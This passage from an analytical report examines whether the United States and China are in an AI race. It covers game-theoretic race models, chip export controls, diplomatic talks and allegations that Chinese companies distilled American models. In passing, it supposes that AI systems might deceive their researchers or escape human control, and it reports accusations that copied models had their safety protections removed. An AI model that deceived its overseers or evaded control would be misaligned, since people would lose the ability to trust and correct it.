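|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Hold back (0.95 against 0.9) | Race (0.3 against 0) | Assurance game |
| 0.80 | Race (0.9 against 0.8) | Race (0.3 against 0) | Prisoner's dilemma |

A government that only wants to be safe would lose little if nobody built ASI, so it is likely to be in the first row. A greedy government, which wants supremacy for its own sake, is more likely to be in the second. Much of Katzke and Futerman's conclusion follows from their assumption that states put survival first. Their conclusion doesn't help us deal with a state that would risk its survival to dominate others.

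Even a government in the first row has to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, because it gains only 0.05 by holding back if its rival does too and loses 0.3 if its rival doesn't. If the dangers are greater, with a 30% risk for a single project and an 80% risk for a race, it has to be only 29% sure. People who think ASI is very dangerous should therefore be more optimistic about cooperation, provided that governments come to agree with them about the danger.

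Lower enmity can remove the need for trust. If the enmity in the first row is 0.25 instead and the rival races, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, because a rival's success is no longer so bad. Joining the race is worth only about 0.53. The government should hold back whatever its rival does.

The RAND study, which has "prisoner's dilemma" in its title, and the model by Roussel and colleagues start from different games. But in both, the outcome depends on how governments weigh the benefits of winning against the dangers.

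Uncertainty may prevent states from cooperating even if restraint is in everyone's interest. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that uncertainty and the unequal distribution of power between states together create a severe collective action problem, in which each state's own incentives lead it away from what would be best for all. On this view, strong agreements on new technologies are unlikely because governments don't yet know what they would be giving up.

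### Does safety always cost speed?

All these race models assume that a competitor has to give up some speed or power to be safer. Stafford and colleagues give examples from history. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded. This would have made the response faster, but Eisenhower knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. During the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil caused more than 15,000 deaths as the armed forces moved rapidly from biplanes to jets.

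They don't think the trade-off always exists, since some designs could be both safer and more effective. This seems likely for AI too, because a system that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful. Competitors have reason to do that kind of safety work even in a race. The models cover safety work that does involve a trade-off, such as delaying a release for another month of tests. Companies' past behavior under pressure is a better guide than any model to how often they face that choice.

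### Does the winner take everything?

A race is less dangerous if the loser can catch up a year later, because losing is then less frightening and enmity is lower. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. According to the review, scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. A country can benefit from such a technology by using it widely, even if another country developed it first.

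Leaks also make a lasting monopoly less likely. Hatz describes research by the philosopher Toby Ord on Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project. Ord argues that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. It's unclear whether this would make a race safer. The prize is worth less if others can copy it, but in the enmity model a smaller lead also leaves the leader less room for precautions.

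When more than one competitor can finish the race, the loser can also cause a disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this leads both sides to take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. In the version where states don't know their capabilities, with an enmity of 1 and both sides contributing equally to the risk, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

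People who believe that the winner takes everything may race accordingly, even if the belief is false. They expect a rival's victory to leave them with nothing, which increases their enmity in the model's sense, and the leader has to cut its precautions in response.

### Do the competitors see the danger?

In the enmity model, every team knows exactly how much risk it takes, but a small error about that risk can make disaster much more likely. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the risk of disaster is 20%. If the follower believes that every risk is a fifth smaller than it really is, overtaking looks more attractive, and the leader has to cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.55 to stay ahead. At that level, the follower thinks overtaking and letting the leader win are both worth 0.48, so it has no reason to overtake. The true risk of disaster is then 45%, even if the leader judges the risk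 correctly.

Telling rivals how close their capabilities are can make them hurry, but convincing an overconfident follower that the technology is dangerous makes the race safer. Convincing only one side may not be enough.

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some physicists remained worried until the first test, in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear is a better explanation for starting the project than for carrying out the test, since Germany had surrendered in May. The German programme had also made much less progress than the Americans had feared. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying later that if he had known the Germans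 would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

Governments would have to both notice the danger of AI and agree about it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable situation would look like. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on something close to this understanding, because a government that sees what it could gain by winning but not the danger has no reason to prefer restraint.

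## Are the United States and China racing to build the most powerful AI?

A race needs at least two competitors trying to reach the same goal first. Several American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else, and American officials often say that their country must beat China. The Chinese government also wants to lead in AI, but its published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy and show little sign of a national drive for superintelligence. China could still have a secret programme or start one later.

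If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, the United States has less to fear from slowing down than many of its officials believe. If the United States hurries, it might also persuade China to join the race.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for AI with goals for 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) says the plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI. South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes it as a programme to overtake the United States, and notes that it became known as a new Sputnik moment for Washington. A country can be a world leader without overtaking anyone, so the second description makes the plan sound more like a race.

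In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around this time, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a fear that China would reach AGI first. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and the ideas spread in Washington that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would keep a lasting advantage.

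In 2024 a congressional commission recommended the "Manhattan Project-like program" mentioned earlier. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of the company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the newly inaugurated President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." That summer the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had a clear end, the moon landing, whereas AI companies will keep improving their systems after any breakthrough.

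Leading figures kept using this language in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". By mid-September Trump had said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes both.

People who agree that America must win disagree about what winning means. Many of Biden's advisers thought it meant reaching AGI first. Several of Trump's doubt that AGI is near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the military idea of victory to building nuclear weapons and the economic idea to securing oil.

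These ideas lead to opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China. A sale helps a rival if the goal is to reach AGI first, but it wins a customer if the goal is to have the world use American technology. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls the race "America's to lose" and criticizes "heavy-handed interventions" meant to slow China or preserve the American lead.

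### Who promotes the race story?

Transformer's article draws on an April 2026 paper that its reporter wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and two others. They trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In its 2025 suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on the data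 used to train AI.

Defence contractors had similar incentives. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, another company that warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings led to this spending, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. But Wang's comparison is hard to reconcile with the figures for private investment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, although these figures leave out government spending.

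Some people who profit from the story of a US-China AI race probably believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the contest over AGI. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in an AI boom, but someone who sincerely expected a boom would make the same investments.

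The critics also have funding ties. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which, as the article discloses, also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's chip policy. The criticism also comes from fewer independent sources than it first seems. Ó hÉigeartaigh has concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an academic paper from October 2026, relies partly on his work to reach the same conclusion.

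### The race as an argument against regulation

When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, he had jogged near Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to win over the Chinese government.

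In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told voters that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." A year later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters made much the same argument. Announcing a Senate hearing the same month as the House vote, Senator Ted Cruz said that the United States should outrace China in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

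Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice. A country drops its safety rules to get ahead and plans to deal with the risks once it has won. Abiri argues that the plan makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow development enough to matter, and being first helps national security more than hasty development harms it.

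The second condition depends on how a rule slows development. A safety test that delays the release of one model by a month shortens the lead by a month, once. A rule that makes all research 10% slower shortens it by about 1.2 months every year, which would use up a one-year lead in ten years and a four-month lead in a little over three. Anyone who claims that a safety rule would let China win should be able to say roughly how long a delay it would cause and whether the delay would recur.

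Some rules may not slow AI development. Abiri notes that companies say well-designed rules make their work smoother, and that uncertainty about legal liability can hold them back. But companies also have reason to praise rules that suit them. And a mandatory safety test would be of little use if it never delayed a dangerous model.

Some people also use the race to argue for regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long cited competition with China to support controls on chip exports, which restrict what American companies can sell. Some Democrats argue that safety rules would strengthen American leadership by making the country's AI more trustworthy. But in both cases, they have to show that a rule helps the United States compete. Arbel and Tokson find this odd, because governments weigh the costs and benefits of rules for medicines, cars and toxic chemicals without first asking which country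 is ahead.

Abiri sees a milder version of the same trade-off in Beijing. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a draft requirement that generative AI services obtain a licence in advance, but kept the rules on political content and the security assessments. Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous" than the draft and a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. But a government may support an industry for economic growth, so the change isn't strong evidence that Chinese officials were thinking about a race. Abiri concedes that Beijing's internal debates are opaque and that outsiders have to infer its motives from public statements and rule changes.

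### What does the Chinese government want?

The best evidence that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence is its own plans. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI across industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's March 2026 five-year plan does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is cautious wording for a national priority. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests it cares more about using AI widely than about inventing it first.

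Translation may add to the confusion. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine smarter than people. A Chinese official who promises to develop it may therefore mean something less dramatic than an American reader would assume.

The government also has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. According to Transformer, a serious state-led AGI project would need this, at least if it followed Silicon Valley's approach of training ever larger models on ever more chips. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that this approach will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A Chinese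 AGI project that followed their advice might look more like a robotics programme than a giant data centre, and American analysts might fail to recognize it.

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. Jernite, Chen and colleagues find more similarity between the two countries in *China's AI Policies*, an unpublished draft. They write that both want AI to drive economic growth and to have global reach, but that the Chinese central government does more to coordinate the companies and organisations involved.

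Chinese leaders treat AI as a matter of national power. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told senior officials that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI "a strategic technology", urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, described AI in the Communist Party's main newspaper as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". These statements show that the speakers think they are in a competition, but not that the goal is superintelligence. A government whose access to foreign chips was under threat would want to make its own even without that goal.

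China is also interested in military uses of AI. In 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI could bring major changes to warfare, and urged countries not to use it to seek military hegemony. China could want AI for drones, surveillance and cyberattacks without wanting a system more intelligent than its leaders. A party that insists on political control has a particular reason to be wary of such a system, though it might also be tempted by the power the system could provide.

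Some Chinese companies do have AGI as their goal, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Transformer argues that their investment is still a fraction of what Western developers spend, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu favours that argument, because Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion, about four times Microsoft's investment, although American companies are together spending hundreds of billions on data centres. If these companies came close to AGI, the Chinese government might adopt their goal, much as some American officials adopted OpenAI's.

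Beijing's public silence about superintelligence should lower estimates of the chance that China has a secret national drive to build it, but it doesn't rule one out. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that such a drive exists. She thinks outsiders would have a 40% chance of seeing no clear sign of it if it existed, and a 95% chance of seeing none if it didn't. Seeing no clear sign should then lower her estimate to about 15%, which is about half her starting figure but still too high to ignore.

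The American government isn't consistently racing either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The paper also notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would determine the world's future would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips needed to build it. Much of the race to AGI is therefore a contest among American companies.

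### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers caught up quickly in the two years before 2025. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from unnamed AI models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri cites these figures and notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The Chatbot Arena figures predate the models of 2026, so they can't show how close the two countries are now. They also measure which answers people like, which may have little to do with how well a model can break into a computer network or speed up research.

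Newer evidence suggests that China is still catching up, but that the United States remains ahead on some important abilities. *The Great AI Game*, which an Austrian foreign-policy institute published in July 2026, reports that models anyone can download consistently match the leading ones within months. After Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an extraordinary ability to find weaknesses in software, JPMorganChase published a report predicting that China "will develop comparable technology", which implies that China didn't have it yet. Trump later estimated the US lead at a year or more, but he had an obvious interest in claiming a large lead.

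A small gap doesn't show that China is racing to be first, because Chinese companies would also stay close behind if they were good at copying what American companies had built. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on hard problems by working through them at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

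Copying can keep a developer within a few months of the leader, but it can't put that developer ahead. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American breakthroughs, a faster American programme will also speed up China's, and an American pause would slow both. If they can make the breakthroughs themselves, an American pause could give them the lead. DeepSeek's work on efficiency suggests that they can make some of them. DeepSeek reported spending only $6 million to train a model that performed about as well as o1, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

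### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner makes the most serious argument for competing hard. He expects AI systems to start improving themselves, compressing years of progress into months. He argues that the country that controlled the resulting systems would have overwhelming military power, and that a dictatorship that controlled them might never fall. If a careful country stopped on its own, a less careful one would build them first. But if the United States were well ahead when the dangerous period began, it could slow down and use some of its lead to work on safety. In his words, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Washington could then use its strong position to establish an international safety regime.

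The enmity model from the previous section supports part of this argument, because the leader can be more cautious when its lead is bigger. The argument requires only that China might continue developing AI if the United States stopped, not that China is racing today.

A country can extend its lead by hurrying, but hurrying also brings the dangerous period closer. Suppose a national effort would add three months to the American lead but bring superintelligence forward by a year. The world would lose twelve months of ordinary safety research and gain three extra months at the end. This is worthwhile only if each of those late months is worth more than four ordinary ones. Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that they would be, because researchers could by then study the dangerous systems directly and use AI to help with the work. But they would also be working under enormous pressure on systems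 that might be trying to deceive them.

The leader must also be willing to use its lead to slow down and make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave some support to this doubt when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was talking about today's military systems, and he might be more cautious about superintelligence. But an official who has spent years arguing that speed wins would find it hard to announce a pause when victory seemed near.

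A national lead also differs from a company's lead. If the best American developer is nine months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can spend only two weeks on extra safety work before it falls behind. The country could use the rest of the nine months only if the leading companies all slowed down together, either by agreement or because the government made them. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on the kind of regulation that politicians and lobbyists often oppose by citing the race.

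A lead might also disappear too quickly to be useful. Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improving AI would create a lasting advantage only if its progress were exponential, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it. If AI capability, by some measure, doubled every three months, a country six months ahead would have systems four times as capable as its rival's, which might be decisive. If it doubled only once a year, the same lead would make them about 1.4 times as capable, which probably wouldn't be enough. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how fast AI can improve itself.

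Two of Katzke and Futerman's objections to a race also apply to Aschenbrenner's plan: China might attack before the United States had finished, and victory could endanger democracy at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that his plan assumes Washington could get Beijing to accept the American safety regime. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be much worse than the other outcomes could still favour competing, but they would need to include these risks when they estimate the value of an American victory.

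### The case for keeping advanced chips from China

Amodei's argument for chip controls avoids one of the main problems with Aschenbrenner's, because controls can lengthen the American lead by slowing China down, without bringing superintelligence closer. Amodei warned that if China built powerful AI first, it "could surpass us economically and militarily". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to important chips. They would then offer to share AI's benefits with other countries, on condition that authoritarian ones became liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military.

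Chips are also harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson argue that most knowledge about AI leaks quickly, but they accept that the machines for making the most advanced chips are an exception. Leads in that industry have lasted for decades because they depend on expensive factories and on skills that engineers can't easily write down. In a debate reported by IT Brief, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who had complained that the company was held back by "bans on shipments of advanced chips" rather than a lack of money. He has an interest in getting more chips, but his complaint still suggests that the export controls have some effect.

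The main reply is that controls encourage Chinese companies to stockpile chips, rent computing power abroad and find ways to need less of it. DeepSeek trained its model on less powerful chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and that the United States later restricted too. Abiri concludes that hardware shortages have pushed Chinese developers towards efficient methods that may be harder to counter. The controls didn't stop progress, but they may have slowed it, since DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips. A country with more chips can also run more copies of an equally good model, so rankings of the best models may understate the value of the controls.

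Sacks makes a different objection. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. This makes sense if China would otherwise soon develop good chips, but much less sense if it would try to develop them anyway.

The controls may also frighten China. In the enmity model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6. But if they also convince China that the United States wants to dominate it, and enmity rises to 0.75, safety falls back to 0.4. Amodei's offer makes this a practical concern, because a Chinese leader who wanted only to stay in power would see a plan to make authoritarian governments choose between democracy and facing a superior military as a plan to remove him.

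### Can talk of a race start one?

Arbel and Tokson worry that the race is what some writers call a hyperstition, a belief that makes itself true because people act on it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, also challenges the idea that two superpowers are in a zero-sum contest. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection's contributors think this idea is powerful mainly because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate. This is plausible, since changing only the name of the game changed how often students cooperated in the Wall Street Game experiment.

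The story of a race can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. The plan's first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing on a panel about AI cooperation with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, claimed that lawmakers calling for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

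But critics who say that talk of a race will cause one also say that China still isn't racing to superintelligence, nine years after Americans began to warn of a race. If they are right about China, the talk has so far affected Beijing's goals less than the word "hyperstition" suggests. Chinese planners seem to have been guided more by their economy and their shortage of chips than by American speeches. They could still change their minds if Washington began a national superintelligence project, because that would be much harder to dismiss than talk.

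## How have Washington and Beijing read each other's AI policies?

American talk of a race may have had little effect on Beijing's aims, but American export controls are harder to ignore. Since 2022 Washington has tried to keep advanced chips out of China, and Beijing has answered with restrictions of its own. Each government says it is protecting itself and suspects the other of trying to hold it back. If both are mainly afraid, as in the spiral model, pressure will make them more hostile. If one of them wants to exploit the other, as in the deterrence model, concessions will encourage it.

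### The chip controls of October 2022

The US Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, describes them as covering advanced chips, chipmaking and supercomputers. The department said China was using such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. But three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader aim, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

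Washington's chip controls applied to civilian buyers as well as military ones. Keeping chips from China's army doesn't necessarily require restricting every Chinese company, but keeping a lead over China probably does. American officials could defend the controls by saying that a chip sold to a civilian company might end up with the army, but Beijing took their breadth as evidence that the army wasn't the real target. The day after Washington announced the controls, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused it of trying to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony".

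China complained to the World Trade Organization that December and pushed harder to make its own chips. This drive for self-reliance predated the controls. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, already called for more home-made chips. But the controls gave Chinese companies a better reason to join the effort, because a company that can buy from Nvidia has little use for a worse chip made at home.

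In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls again. The day after Washington announced the changes, China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The two countries also matched each other's restraint. During a trade truce in November 2025, China suspended its ban for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) did the same with a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies.

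Either a spiral or a Chinese determination to overtake the United States could explain the tit-for-tat, since China would have built its own chips and retaliated against the controls in both cases. To tell them apart, it would help to know whether Chinese spending on chips rose faster after October 2022 than before, how far the Chinese army depended on American chips, and what China did when Washington relaxed the controls.

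Washington partly ran that last test in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips and introduced case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half its shipments to US customers. Sales to military buyers remained prohibited, and Chinese buyers had to stop barred parties from using the chips remotely.

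In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, "as they try to build out their own chip stack". Reuters reports that he thought China was probably many years behind. The lack of orders is mild evidence that Beijing wasn't sprinting to beat the United States, since a government doing so would presumably have wanted as many of these chips as it could get. It doesn't show that the offer reassured Beijing, because a buyer would be reckless to depend again on a supplier that keeps changing the rules. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad.

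### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023, at a summit near San Francisco, the two governments agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. Their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated the Americans' fears of AI escaping human control as almost theoretical, and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

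Both sides came to discuss more than safety. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, and the White House said its delegation had raised China's misuse of the technology.

Sullivan later gave the newspaper two explanations for the Chinese response. One was distrust. He said Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a trap. The other was that they were less interested in AGI than Americans were, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

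If distrust was the main problem, the Americans needed to make a concession that would be damaging for a country laying a trap, but if the danger seemed abstract, they needed better evidence of it. Events in 2026 give some support to the explanation that the danger seemed abstract. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore reviving the talks. The chip controls were still in place, so they can't have been an absolute obstacle to considering talks.

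Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, is more suspicious and doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. Some Americans saw a trap in Geneva, as Chinese officials may have. The newspaper says people in Washington worry about a pattern in which China wins concessions by saying it is behind. American officials now believe that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a later cybersecurity deal with the Obama administration put American companies at a disadvantage.

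In the spiral model, the Chinese delegation brought up chip controls because it was afraid of them. In the deterrence model, it used American worries about runaway AI as leverage to get the controls lifted. The delegation's instructions would probably show which explanation is right, but they are secret. Washington could have usefully tested the two explanations by offering separate talks on chips and seeing whether the Chinese side then engaged on runaway AI.

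That November, in Peru, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement is evidence against the strong version of Sullivan's claim, that Beijing treats any proposed limit as a trap. It isn't strong evidence of trust, because a government that never meant to let AI launch its missiles would give up nothing by agreeing.

### DeepSeek and the charge of copying

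When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek let anyone download the model, which would make little sense if it were a decisive national weapon but would be a good way to take customers from American companies.

OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy its models. DeepSeek's researchers denied this to the reviewers of their paper, which Nature published that September. They said their training data came from the web, so it would have included some text generated by other companies' models.

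In April 2026 the White House science and technology office took up the companies' accusation, alleging that Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The Los Angeles Times reports that the office also accused them of deliberately removing the models' safety protections, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing any of this. If Chinese companies copied American models to save money, the copying is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

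Distillation also differs from espionage, and the evidence for each is separate. A company can distill a model by putting questions to a commercial service and keeping the answers, though it may have to open false accounts. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. They later added charges of economic espionage, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government.

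Americans who accept that Chinese companies trail in AI still disagree about why. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, says many people in the American AI world can't believe that China isn't focused on AGI. They wonder whether its stated interest in applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Remler thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. He says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese labs have said they may never catch up.

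Defenders of the spiral model could say that the chip controls pushed Chinese companies into copying, while defenders of the deterrence model could say that those companies took advantage of systems American companies had left open. Both could be right about the same company, since copying costs less than inventing whether or not chips are scarce. If Chinese companies with plenty of computing power copied just as much, the controls would not explain the copying well. The copying would be much better evidence about the state's intentions if there were proof that officials had ordered it or that the army had received the results.

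### September to November 2026

Trump complained at the September summit that "they want to stop our progress," but this was only one of his reasons for not sharing American AI. CBS News also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That reason would apply even if China were friendly, so reassurance from Beijing would not remove it.

About three weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or require licenses for exports of 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, says the ban would cover AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. It would also cover services built on large models trained on what China classes as "core data". The commerce ministry called its new controls "precise and limited".

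American officials could welcome a Chinese ban on exporting tools for cyberattacks, because they don't want these tools to spread either. They could also take the ban as a sign that China has such tools, or expects to have them soon, and plans to keep them for itself, since an export ban wouldn't restrict their use within China.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and that data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. To close this gap, the new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI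 chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would close "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering with "normal trade". Both men were partly talking about the same rented computers. The Commerce Department now says its rules have prohibited the rentals since 2023, but it didn't clearly say so at the time. A Chinese company could therefore have thought it was obeying the law while an American official thought the company was evading it.

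Xinhua reported that Washington had cited a high risk of illegal diversion through Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Guo knew of this explanation but didn't accept it. He said the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" and was suppressing China's high-tech industries.

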